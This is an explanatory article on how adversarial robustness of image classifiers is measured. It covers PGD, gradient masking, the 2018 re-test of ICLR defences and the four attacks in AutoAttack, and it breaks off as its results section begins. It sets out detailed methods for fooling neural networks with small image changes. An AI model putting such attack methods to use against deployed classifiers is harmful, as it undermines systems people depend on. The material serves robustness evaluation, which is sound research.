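# AutoAttack and RobustBench: how a standard test for image-classifier robustness works, and whether language models have one

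## Why robustness claims were unreliable before 2020

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that measures how easily small changes to a picture fool an image classifier, a program (nowadays a neural network) that sorts pictures into a predefined list of classes. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, and *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on it. Both projects began because researchers kept publishing classifiers that seemed to withstand such changes, and other researchers kept showing soon afterwards that most of them did not.

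### Small changes, and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. In a well-known case from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda by adding a pattern too faint to see, and the network GoogLeNet classified the result as a gibbon. Each pixel value changed by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

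Their explanation is mainly that small changes to many inputs add up. A network sums many weighted inputs, and each input can shift slightly in the direction that raises the sum. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by at most ε can move the output by εmn. That product grows with the number of inputs, and images have thousands of them.

To test a defence, researchers must first define a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal (any wrong answer or a particular one), the attacker's knowledge, and the changes the attacker may make to the input. A white-box attacker can use the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker can use only its outputs. The perturbation budget, written ε, limits the size of the change.

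The size of a change to a picture depends on the choice of norm. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one number. The usual budget is 8/255, so every number may rise or fall by up to 8 steps, and a red value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. Many papers rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1 and write the same budget as 0.031. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, with a usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 on the rescaled numbers. An attacker could use all of that to move one value by half its range, or spread it evenly and move every value by a little over 2 steps. The pictures within budget of an original form the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 "ball" around it.

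### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is stricter. A picture counts only if the model classifies it correctly under every change within the budget:

robust accuracy = share of test pairs (x, y) for which the model answers y at x + δ, for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Robustness is hard to measure because the condition must hold for all candidate pictures. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values has up to 17 possible settings, so the number of candidates around one photograph can have about 3,780 digits. Nobody can try them all, and no general shortcut is available. Croce and colleagues note that exact computation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means no one knows an algorithm that is fast in every case.

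So researchers attack the model and count the pictures it still classifies correctly. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test pictures right, and an attacker finds adversarial examples for 400 of those. Robust accuracy is then at most 50%, because the other 500 pictures may be safe or the attacker may have missed adversarial examples that exist. The measured value is an upper bound on the true one, so a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

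Certified methods instead prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, but the bound is often far below the true value, especially for networks not trained for certification. Exact verifiers avoid this gap, but *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) still describes them as taking exponential time in the worst case.

The two bounds are occasionally close. One classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST) had a proved lower bound of 93.32%. Its developers reported 96.38% under their own attacks, and Croce and Hein lowered that to 93.96%. The true value is therefore known to within one percentage point, and the original figure was at least 2.4 points too high. Most models have no such proof, so readers can rely only on the attack results.

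### PGD and adversarial training

Nearly all strong attacks follow the gradient. The loss L is a number that is high when the model's answer is wrong, and its gradient with respect to the picture shows which way to nudge each value to push the loss up. Goodfellow and colleagues took one full-sized step in that direction, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller ones:

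xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the picture after t steps, y is its correct class, θ is the model's weights and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each pixel value, up or down. The projection Π then returns the picture to the allowed set. For the ℓ∞ norm, this means clipping any pixel value that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit.

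Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the centre of both attack and defence. They wrote robust training as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of the average, over (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. Adversarial training alternates between the two by running PGD on each batch of training images, then updating the weights on the altered images instead of the originals. For CIFAR-10, the team used 7 PGD steps of size 2 and limited the total change in each pixel value to 8, both on the 0–255 scale.

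The resulting network scored 87.3% on clean pictures, against 95.2% with ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under one-step FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. A paper that tested only with FGSM would have overstated the network's robustness by about ten points compared with 20-step PGD, even though this network doesn't hide the gradients that both attacks use.

To test whether a better attack could lower accuracy much further, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients of the loss would do much better. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own model. Three years later, Croce and Hein lowered its robust accuracy from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, a small drop by the standards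 of the field. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) still call adversarial training the canonical approach among defences without a proof of robustness.

### Gradient masking

PGD needs a useful gradient, and a defence can remove it without making the model any more robust. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) gives a very simple example. If a classifier outputs "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat", a tiny change to the picture shifts the percentages slightly, and an attacker can use that shift. If the same classifier outputs only the word "airplane", tiny changes no longer alter the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. The model still misclassifies every picture it misclassified before, but PGD can no longer find those pictures.

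An attacker can get around hidden gradients by querying the defended model, training a substitute on its answers, computing adversarial examples on the substitute and using them against the original. Defensive distillation, a method that trains a network on the probability outputs of an earlier one, had seemed very effective. Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) cites a fall in attack success from 95% to 0.5%. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which introduced the term "gradient masking", reports that FGSM failed when run directly on a distilled digit classifier, but that examples it generated on an undistilled substitute fooled the classifier.

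Masking can also arise unintentionally. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues studied networks trained only on one-step attacks. Such training can reach a low loss by making the network robust, or by making its loss surface so irregular near each image that a single gradient step points in a useless direction. They found that the second had happened. On one large network, adversarial images computed from its own gradients produced an error rate of 26.6%, while images computed on a different, undefended network produced 36.3%. An attacker with full knowledge of a model should do at least as well as one without it, so a result like this suggests that the attack using the network's own gradients was failing.

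### The 2018 re-test

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that argued for a defence's white-box robustness without a proof. They attacked each defence within its own stated threat model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly.

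| Method | What it does | Pictures | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Recodes each colour value as a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags suspicious inputs by their distance to neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or reassembles the picture | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
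| Random resizing and padding | Rescales the picture at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the picture towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Swaps the picture for a similar one from an image generator | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds examples made against an earlier network | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

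The budgets differ between rows, so the percentages can't be used to rank the methods. Only the methods in the last two rows did not mask gradients, and the re-test could not refute the original claims for them, though the claimed figure for cascade training was only 16%.

Thermometer encoding shows how the failure worked. With ten levels, it turns a colour value of 0.66 into 1111110000. The output changes only in steps, so it has no useful gradient. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues ran the network forward unchanged but replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, a technique they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Accuracy fell to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves on its own. The original paper already contained a clue, because examples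 transferred from another model had cut accuracy to 67%, lower than under the white-box attack.

The team attacked defences that rely on randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws. The inventors of one such defence, random resizing, had dismissed a stronger attack of this sort as "computationally impossible" and reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack they ran. The averaged attack reduced the defence's accuracy to zero.

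The re-testers also made a mistake, which Dhillon and Carlini (2020) corrected in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*. Carlini's re-implementation of that defence had weakened it by omitting a step, the averaging of outputs over several runs. The 2018 attack mostly failed against the correct version. A modified attack then cut accuracy to 0.1%, so the conclusion that the defence was broken was still right, but for two years it had been based on a faulty test. Dhillon and Carlini found the error only because both teams had released their code.

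### The 2019 guidelines and their limits

Several of the people involved then wrote guidelines for testing defences properly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) was co-written by researchers from Google Brain, MIT and Tübingen, including Mądry and Goodfellow. Its main recommendation is to use adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence with knowledge of how it works. Researchers who have finished a defence should then try as hard as they can to break it. According to the guidelines, running existing attacks at their default settings is not enough, because those settings were tuned against other defences.

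A long checklist follows. Some items check for masked gradients: many-step attacks should beat one-step attacks, white-box attacks should beat black-box ones, and a large enough perturbation budget should reduce any model's accuracy to the level of guessing. Others cover how to report results, such as counting a picture as robust only if every attack fails on it. If two attacks each fool a model on 40% of the pictures, and never on the same ones, its accuracy is at most 20%, but a table listing the attacks separately would show 60% for each.

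The team did not present the list as a test to pass, calling its items neither necessary nor sufficient and telling readers not to follow it blindly. That is sensible advice, but it makes the outcome depend on the skill and persistence of the evaluators, who are usually the defence's inventors and would have to want their own idea to fail. Outsiders who want to check a defence may have to re-implement it first, which took five times as long as the attacks in the ICLR study, according to Carlini and colleagues.

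Croce and Hein called the 2019 guidelines seminal but insufficient, since "even papers trying to follow these guidelines can fail" to evaluate a defence properly. They blamed the lack of a procedure that works reliably without being retuned for each new defence. AutoAttack was their attempt at one, and they proposed it as a minimum test for new defences. It combines two new versions of PGD with two existing attacks and runs all four at the same settings on every defence. According to the guidelines, however, attacks that aren't adapted to the defence are of very little use.

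## How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack consists of four attacks: FAB, Square Attack, and two versions of Auto-PGD, a self-adjusting form of PGD. Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD because researchers often choose the wrong step size or loss function for ordinary PGD.

One network shows how much both choices matter. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) tested a CIFAR-10 classifier for which Pang and colleagues had reported 31.4% robust accuracy at 8/255. PGD at its default step size left the classifier with 90.2% accuracy. Croce and Hein then divided its logits, the raw class scores it turns into probabilities, by a million. This doesn't change the classifier's answers, because the highest score stays the highest. PGD now reduced accuracy to 12.9%, and to 2.5% with steps five times as large.

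### Auto-PGD

PGD moves every pixel value by the same fixed amount, called the step size, at each iteration. If the step size is too large, the attack keeps overshooting, and if it is too small, the attack never gets far from its starting point. The best step size differs from model to model. Running more iterations doesn't help much. When Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations on some well-known robust networks, the loss levelled off early at all but the smallest step sizes, and the smallest gave no better final results.

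With Auto-PGD, the user sets only the number of iterations. Each iteration has two parts:

zᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵗ)) )

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + 0.75 · (zᵗ⁺¹ − xᵗ) + 0.25 · (xᵗ − xᵗ⁻¹) )

The top line is an ordinary PGD step of size η, which leads to a provisional point z. The bottom line goes only three quarters of the way to z and adds a quarter of the previous move. This is a momentum term, and the weight of 0.75 is the constant that the paper calls α. (For the ℓ2 norm, the attack uses the gradient scaled to length 1 instead of its sign.)

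Suppose the last iteration lowered a colour value from 122 to 118, the gradient now points up, and the step size η is 4. An ordinary step would return the value to 122. Auto-PGD adds three quarters of that step (+3) and a quarter of the previous move (−1), so the value ends at 120. Momentum damps sudden reversals, which is useful early on, when the steps are very large.

The step size η starts at 2ε. When ε is 8/255, that is 16 colour levels, the full width of the allowed range, so one ordinary step could move a value from its lower limit to its upper limit. Large steps let the attack explore the whole ball, and small steps let it improve on the best point it has found. Auto-PGD shifts from exploring to improving by halving η only when progress has stalled.

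It checks for this at fixed moments. As fractions of the total number of iterations, the checkpoints are p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.22 and then

pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max( pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06 )

Each interval is 0.03 shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 0.06. With 100 iterations, the intervals last 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6 iterations. The checkpoints therefore fall at 0, 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one after the start, the attack halves η if either of these conditions holds:

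- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack did not halve η at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

At iteration 22, for example, the 75% rule keeps the current η only if at least 17 of the 22 steps succeeded. The rule about the highest loss guards against cycles. An attack could repeatedly raise the loss on three steps and lose all the gains on the fourth, and it would still satisfy the 75% rule every time.

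Whenever Auto-PGD halves the step size η, it also returns to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there, since a more local search makes most sense around the best candidate. If it halves η at all seven checkpoints, from iteration 22 to iteration 93, η shrinks from 16 colour steps to an eighth of a colour step.

The schedule scales with the total number of iterations. The first check comes after 6 iterations in a run of 25, and after 220 in a run of 1,000. Croce and Hein tested this on adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran PGD with momentum at seven fixed step sizes between 2ε and ε/100, and Auto-PGD at six run lengths from 25 to 1,000 iterations. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss at every run length. Its loss rose more slowly in longer runs but ended higher, because those runs spent more time exploring.

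### Why cross-entropy can fail

A better step size is no help if the gradient is zero. Most PGD attacks maximize the cross-entropy loss, the function that most classifiers minimize in training. Write z(i) for the logit of class i, p(i) for its probability and y for the correct class. Then

p(i) = exp z(i) / sum over all j of exp z(j)

CE = −log p(y)

and the gradient with respect to the picture is

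∇CE = (p(y) − 1) · ∇z(y) + sum over i ≠ y of p(i) · ∇z(i)

Each logit's gradient has a multiplier. If the network is nearly certain of the correct class, p(y) is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every multiplier is close to 0.

Suppose there are three classes with logits 5, 3 and 1, and the correct class has the 5. The probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the multipliers are −0.133, 0.117 and 0.016, which the attack can use. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives 500, 300 and 100. The network's answer stays the same, but the probability of the runner-up falls to e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷. The 32-bit numbers that neural networks usually run on can't represent a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores a zero. It also stores p(y) as exactly 1, so all three multipliers become zero.

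Under the ℓ∞ norm, PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it still works when the gradient is tiny but stops moving when the gradient is zero. Very large logits are enough to cause this form of gradient masking, without a special component such as the thermometer encoding that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018.

### The Difference of Logits Ratio loss

To avoid this problem, Croce and Hein proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. They called it the Difference of Logits Ratio, or DLR. With the logits sorted from largest to smallest as z₁ ≥ z₂ ≥ z₃ and so on, it is

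DLR = −( z(y) − highest logit of any other class ) / ( z₁ − z₃ )

For the logits 5, 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. For 500, 300 and 100, it is −200/400, also −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by a constant multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, and a constant added to all of them cancels out in both differences. Since rescaling the logits doesn't change the loss for any picture, it doesn't change the loss's gradient with respect to the picture either.

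The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 when the network classifies the image correctly and is positive when it doesn't. If the first two logits in the example were swapped, so that the correct class had 3 and a wrong class had 5, the loss would be +0.5. The denominator also biases the search towards points with the top two logits close together and the third well behind, where a small further change can alter the answer.

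In 2016, Carlini and Wagner used the numerator of this fraction as a loss. It contains no exponentials, so it avoids the worst problems with cross-entropy. But it still scales with the logits, so a defence that rescaled them drastically enough could in principle mask its gradient.

AutoAttack uses DLR in a targeted form, which pushes the picture towards one chosen wrong class t:

Targeted DLR = −( z(y) − z(t) ) / ( z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2 )

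The denominator has to change because the original one fails when the correct class has the highest logit and the target has the third highest. In that case z(y) − z(t) equals the original denominator, z₁ − z₃, so the fraction is always 1 and the attack has no gradient to follow. Replacing z₃ with the average of the third and fourth logits avoids this. With logits of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the third class as the target, the loss is −4/4.5, or about −0.89, and it rises as the target's logit gains on the correct one.

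Targeting several wrong classes in turn usually works better than restarting an untargeted attack. Croce and Hein compared five random restarts of untargeted DLR with one targeted run for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs), the targeted attack reduced accuracy further on 35 of 36 models, by up to 12.5 additional percentage points. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the untargeted attack was usually slightly stronger.

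A CIFAR-10 classifier by Atzmon and colleagues shows how much the choice of loss can matter. It classifies 81.30% of unaltered pictures correctly. At a budget of 0.031, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowers its accuracy only to 79.67%, which would make the classifier by far the most robust network of its day. Auto-PGD with targeted DLR lowers it to 41.16%. Croce and Hein found that the cross-entropy gradients were zero in almost every position, and that dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD effective. The network's developers had themselves reported 43.17%, so they had evidently not relied on plain cross-entropy, but someone else testing it with off-the-shelf PGD could easily have been misled.

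### Auto-PGD against ordinary PGD

Croce and Hein also compared Auto-PGD with ordinary PGD on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. They ran six versions of PGD, with and without momentum at three step sizes (ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε), and gave every attack 100 iterations and five restarts. For each model, they compared Auto-PGD with the best of the six versions. This favors PGD, because in practice nobody knows beforehand which version will do best.

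| Loss | Models on which Auto-PGD beat all six PGD versions | Average robust accuracy, best single PGD version | Average robust accuracy, Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR (untargeted) | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The automatic step size lowers the average by one or two points. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowers it by more than five, so the loss matters more. The Carlini–Wagner loss does almost as well as DLR on average, but on individual models it is up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better. For the six models trained for ℓ2 robustness, the choice of loss makes hardly any difference.

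Auto-PGD does worse than ordinary PGD mainly on models that mask their gradients, where PGD with the extreme step size of 2ε does best. On a network by Zhang and Wang, PGD with that step size and cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy to 57.31%, while Auto-PGD reduced it only to 62.03%. Croce and Hein suggest that PGD with such a large step amounts to a random search partly guided by the gradient, and that this works better when the gradient is unreliable. AutoAttack adds other kinds of attack to handle these models.

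### FAB

PGD and Auto-PGD search for any adversarial example within a distance ε of the original image. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) searches for the smallest change that alters the network's prediction, and an evaluator then checks whether that change is no larger than ε. One FAB run therefore gives the robust accuracy at every ε, whereas PGD needs a separate run for each.

The attack is based on the decision boundary, the surface where the correct class c and some other class l have equal logits. For a neural network this surface is curved and has no simple formula. FAB replaces it with a flat approximation based on the values and gradients of the logits at the current point, x. The distance from x to that flat surface is then

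distance = | z(l) − z(c) | / ‖ ∇z(l) − ∇z(c) ‖

For an ℓ∞ attack, the norm in the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of all the entries. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 and this sum is 100, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The estimated distance is then 0.02, or about 5 colour steps, which is within the usual budget of 8. Multiplying the logits by 100 would raise the lead to 200 and the sum to 10,000, so the distance would still be 0.02. Croce and Hein proved that rescaling or shifting the logits never changes the output of the whole algorithm. The algorithm also has no step size, since the distance to the boundary determines how far to move.

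One iteration works as follows:

1. FAB selects a flat boundary. In the original version this is the nearest one among all the wrong classes.
2. It computes the closest point on that boundary to the current picture, and also the closest point to the original picture, counting only points with legal pixel values.
3. It moves to a weighted average of the two. In the CIFAR-10 experiments the original picture's share was at most 10%. The attack also overshoots by 5% to make sure of crossing the real boundary.
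4. If the network now answers wrongly, FAB saves the new picture if it is closer to the original than any earlier success. It then moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there.

After the last iteration, three quick interpolation steps along the line between the best picture and the original reduce the change a little further.

FAB takes the idea of stepping to a flattened boundary from DeepFool, a 2016 attack. DeepFool stops at the first wrong answer and doesn't move back towards the original picture. FAB repeatedly crosses the boundary and moves back, which leads it to a boundary point closer to the original. Across 30 combinations of MNIST and CIFAR-10 models and ℓ∞ budgets, average accuracy was 58.81% under DeepFool, 46.07% under PGD with 100 restarts and 45.47% under FAB with 100 restarts. FAB's lead over PGD was much larger in the ℓ2 norm, where accuracy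 was 35.57% under FAB and 44.94% under PGD. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was about a percentage point better than FAB in both norms.

FAB did best on the classifier by Pang and colleagues that ordinary PGD had failed to break. Without tuning or rescaling the logits, it reduced the share of images classified correctly to 0.3%.

The original version computes a gradient for every class at each iteration, which takes a lot of computation on datasets with many classes, such as ImageNet with its 1,000. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which considers only the boundary between the correct class and one chosen target. Each iteration then needs only the gradient of the difference between those two classes' logits, however many classes there are. Any wrong answer still counts as a success, even if it isn't the target class.

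### Square Attack

FAB also needs useful gradients, though it uses them differently. Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is a black-box attack that uses no gradients. It makes random changes to an image, reads the classifier's class scores, and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified.

In the ℓ∞ version, the attack first divides the picture into vertical stripes one pixel wide and, in each stripe, randomly raises or lowers each of the three colour values by the full ε. It then repeatedly picks a square at a random position, chooses +ε or −ε at random for each colour, and applies that change to the whole square. After each change, it keeps the new square if the correct class's lead over its nearest rival shrinks, and otherwise restores the previous picture.

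This is far more efficient than altering pixels at random, for two reasons. First, the attack keeps every value at the limit of its allowed range (unless that would make it darker than black or brighter than white), so it never uses a query to try a smaller change than it could make. Second, the patches are square. Most image classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide small square filters across the picture. A square patch of one colour completely fills more filter positions than a scattered or elongated patch with the same number of pixels, so it has more effect on what the network computes next.

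The squares shrink as the search goes on, for much the same reason that Auto-PGD's steps do. AutoAttack starts with squares that cover 80% of the picture, or about 29 × 29 of the 32 × 32 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. It follows a schedule designed for 10,000 queries but stops after 5,000, before the squares reach their smallest sizes.

Square Attack is the weakest of the four attacks on most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, as would normally be expected of a random search compared with attacks that use the gradient. On the network by Mądry and colleagues, it leaves 53.10% accuracy, while Auto-PGD with targeted DLR leaves 44.28%. But on all nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested, Square Attack left the lowest accuracy or tied for it.

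Square Attack is mainly useful against networks whose gradients are uninformative. Xiao and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 classifier that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the picture make the classifier's output jump, so the gradient is a poor guide to what happens a short distance away. FAB found no adversarial examples and left accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

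### Combining the four attacks

AutoAttack runs the attacks in a fixed order, and each one works only on the pictures that have survived so far. These are the standard settings:

| Attack | What it uses | Effort per picture | Approximate network passes if nothing succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Gradients | 1 run of 100 iterations | 200 |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Gradients | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each | 1,800 |
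| Targeted FAB | Gradients | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each | 2,700 |
| Square Attack | Class scores | 1 run of 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

A pass is one run of the network, either forwards to get its scores or backwards to get a gradient. Auto-PGD needs two passes per iteration and FAB needs three. A picture that withstands every attack therefore takes about 9,700 passes, more than half of them for Square Attack. The first attack, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, takes at most 200 passes per picture. It is weak but worth running because it quickly removes the easy pictures before the slower attacks begin.

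The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered picture. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes for each picture, so the attack tries them all. On ImageNet, it tries fewer than 1% of the wrong classes.

Croce and Hein (2020) describe the ensemble as parameter-free. Its attacks contain many constants, such as the 0.75 and the 0.22 in Auto-PGD, but the designers have fixed them all. In the public AutoAttack code, the user supplies the model, the test images, the norm and ε. Someone testing a new defence therefore can't make it look more robust by choosing a poor step size without openly departing from the standard version.

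The one important change to that version came in August 2020, when Croce and Hein replaced the untargeted forms of DLR and FAB with the targeted ones to make the ensemble more accurate and practical for datasets with many classes. A slower option called AutoAttack+ runs both forms, with five restarts for each untargeted attack. A version for the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all the values, followed in March 2021.

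AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, as the 2019 guidelines recommend. Accuracy under the full ensemble is therefore often lower than under its strongest single attack. A CIFAR-10 network by Kim and Wang shows this effect. Its clean accuracy is 91.51%, and they had reported 57.23% under attack.

| Attack on Kim and Wang's network | Robust accuracy left |
|---|---|
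| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 56.64% |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 35.93% |
| Targeted FAB | 35.41% |
| Square Attack | 61.30% |
| All four together | 34.22% |

FAB is the strongest single attack here. The test set has 10,000 pictures, so the gap between 35.41% and 34.22% means the other three attacks fooled the classifier on 119 pictures where FAB had failed. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, run alone, would have seemed to confirm the inventors' figure.

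On most adversarially trained networks, the gain from combining attacks is much smaller. On one network by Carmon and colleagues, the best single attack left 59.54% of pictures correctly classified and the ensemble left 59.53%, a difference of one picture. The stronger reason for using several attacks is that any one of them can fail badly on a particular model. The next table shows the worst case for each attack in Croce and Hein's tests of 49 deterministic models.

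| Attack | Accuracy it left | Accuracy the best single attack left | Shortfall in points | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 89.48% | 0.00% | 89.5 | Pang and colleagues (2020) |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 32.34% | 20.44% | 11.9 | Xiao and colleagues (2020) |
| Targeted FAB | 79.28% | 20.44% | 58.8 | Xiao and colleagues (2020) |
| Square Attack | 88.55% | 0.01% | 88.5 | Pang and colleagues (2019) |

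(The paper's main text gives 70 points as Square Attack's worst shortfall, but its appendix includes the larger one.) Auto-PGD with cross-entropy failed on the same network where ordinary PGD had failed, so the automatic step size made almost no difference there. Targeted DLR broke that network completely. It is by far the most dependable of the four attacks, and its one large shortfall is on the network with the jumping output.

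AutoAttack can also overestimate a model's robustness. It reduced that network's accuracy to 18.50%, but when Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy on a sample of 500 pictures fell to 8.0%. If only one of the four attacks works on a model, the result depends heavily on how long that attack runs.

### What each attack adds, and at what cost

Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More?*, measured how much each attack contributes on newer models. They ran the sequence on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and recorded the share that the network got wrong after each stage. Three of their networks were adversarially trained, and the fourth was one known to mask its gradients. These are the ℓ∞ results with random starting points:

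| Share of pictures the network gets wrong after | WideResNet | PreActResNet | XCiT | Gradient-masking network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.0% | 65.6% |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 76.7% |
| Targeted FAB | 32.2% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 76.7% |
| Square Attack | 32.2% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 86.3% |

On the three adversarially trained networks, FAB and Square Attack together succeeded on only one additional picture out of 3,000. On the WideResNet, they raised the average number of passes per picture from 1,440 to 6,683 and more than quadrupled the running time. Melis and colleagues conclude that the extra computation isn't justified for models that do not mask gradients.

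But an evaluator with a new defence does not yet know whether it masks gradients. On the network that did mask them, leaving out Square Attack would have overstated robust accuracy by almost ten points. The shorter sequence seems reasonable for routine checks during development, or for another variant of ordinary adversarial training. The slow attacks are the most likely to expose a problem in a defence that works in a new way. In these results, FAB has the weakest case for inclusion of the four attacks, since it added nothing even on the gradient-masking network, but four models are too few to be sure.

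### Models that give random answers

Some defences add randomness, so the same picture can get different answers on different runs. This interferes with every attack in the ensemble, because the gradient changes between runs and an adversarial example that works once may fail the next time. Croce and colleagues also point out that the usual definition of robust accuracy doesn't apply if the model has no single answer for a given picture.

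Croce and Hein adapted the attacks for such models by averaging. At each step, Auto-PGD computes the gradient 20 times at the same point and follows the mean. Athalye and colleagues had used this technique, called Expectation over Transformation, against random resizing in 2018. Square Attack keeps a new square only if it helps on average over 20 runs of the network. Because this takes 20 times as long, Croce and Hein cut the search to 1,000 iterations.

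FAB is poorly suited to randomized classifiers because it looks for the smallest change to an image that causes a misclassification. Its adversarial examples therefore lie on the decision boundary or just across it, where a slight random change in the network is enough to make them fail. AutoAttack's developers left FAB out for three of the nine randomized classifiers they tested. On a randomized classifier by Grathwohl and colleagues, accuracy was 63.07% under FAB and 11.69% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.

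Cross-entropy, the less reliable loss on ordinary models, gives the best results on randomized ones. Auto-PGD lowered that classifier's accuracy to 11.69% with cross-entropy and to 15.88% with DLR, and the order was the same on all nine randomized models in the study. Maximizing cross-entropy drives down the network's confidence in the correct class, and an example far past the decision boundary is more likely to stay misclassified after the next random shift than one that has only just crossed it.

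The public code has a setting named "rand" for these models. It runs fewer attacks than the procedure in the paper. It uses only the two untargeted versions of Auto-PGD, each with 20 gradient computations per step, and omits Square Attack, the one attack that doesn't need gradients.

The code also has a flaw in how it counts successes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoAttackFix*, a modified version of the software, that AutoAttack runs the network only once to decide whether a picture is adversarial. Suppose a picture fools a randomized classifier only one time in ten. If it does so during the check, AutoAttack records a success and stops working on the picture, although the classifier will usually answer correctly nine times in ten. A later attack might have found a picture that fools the classifier every time, but AutoAttack doesn't run it, so the network looks more robust in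 a final evaluation than it is. Liu and colleagues changed the selection rule to account for the randomness.

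## What AutoAttack found in published defences

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on defences from 35 papers, most of which had appeared at leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences since 2018. They tested 49 deterministic models, all with the same settings, and ran nine tests on randomised models.

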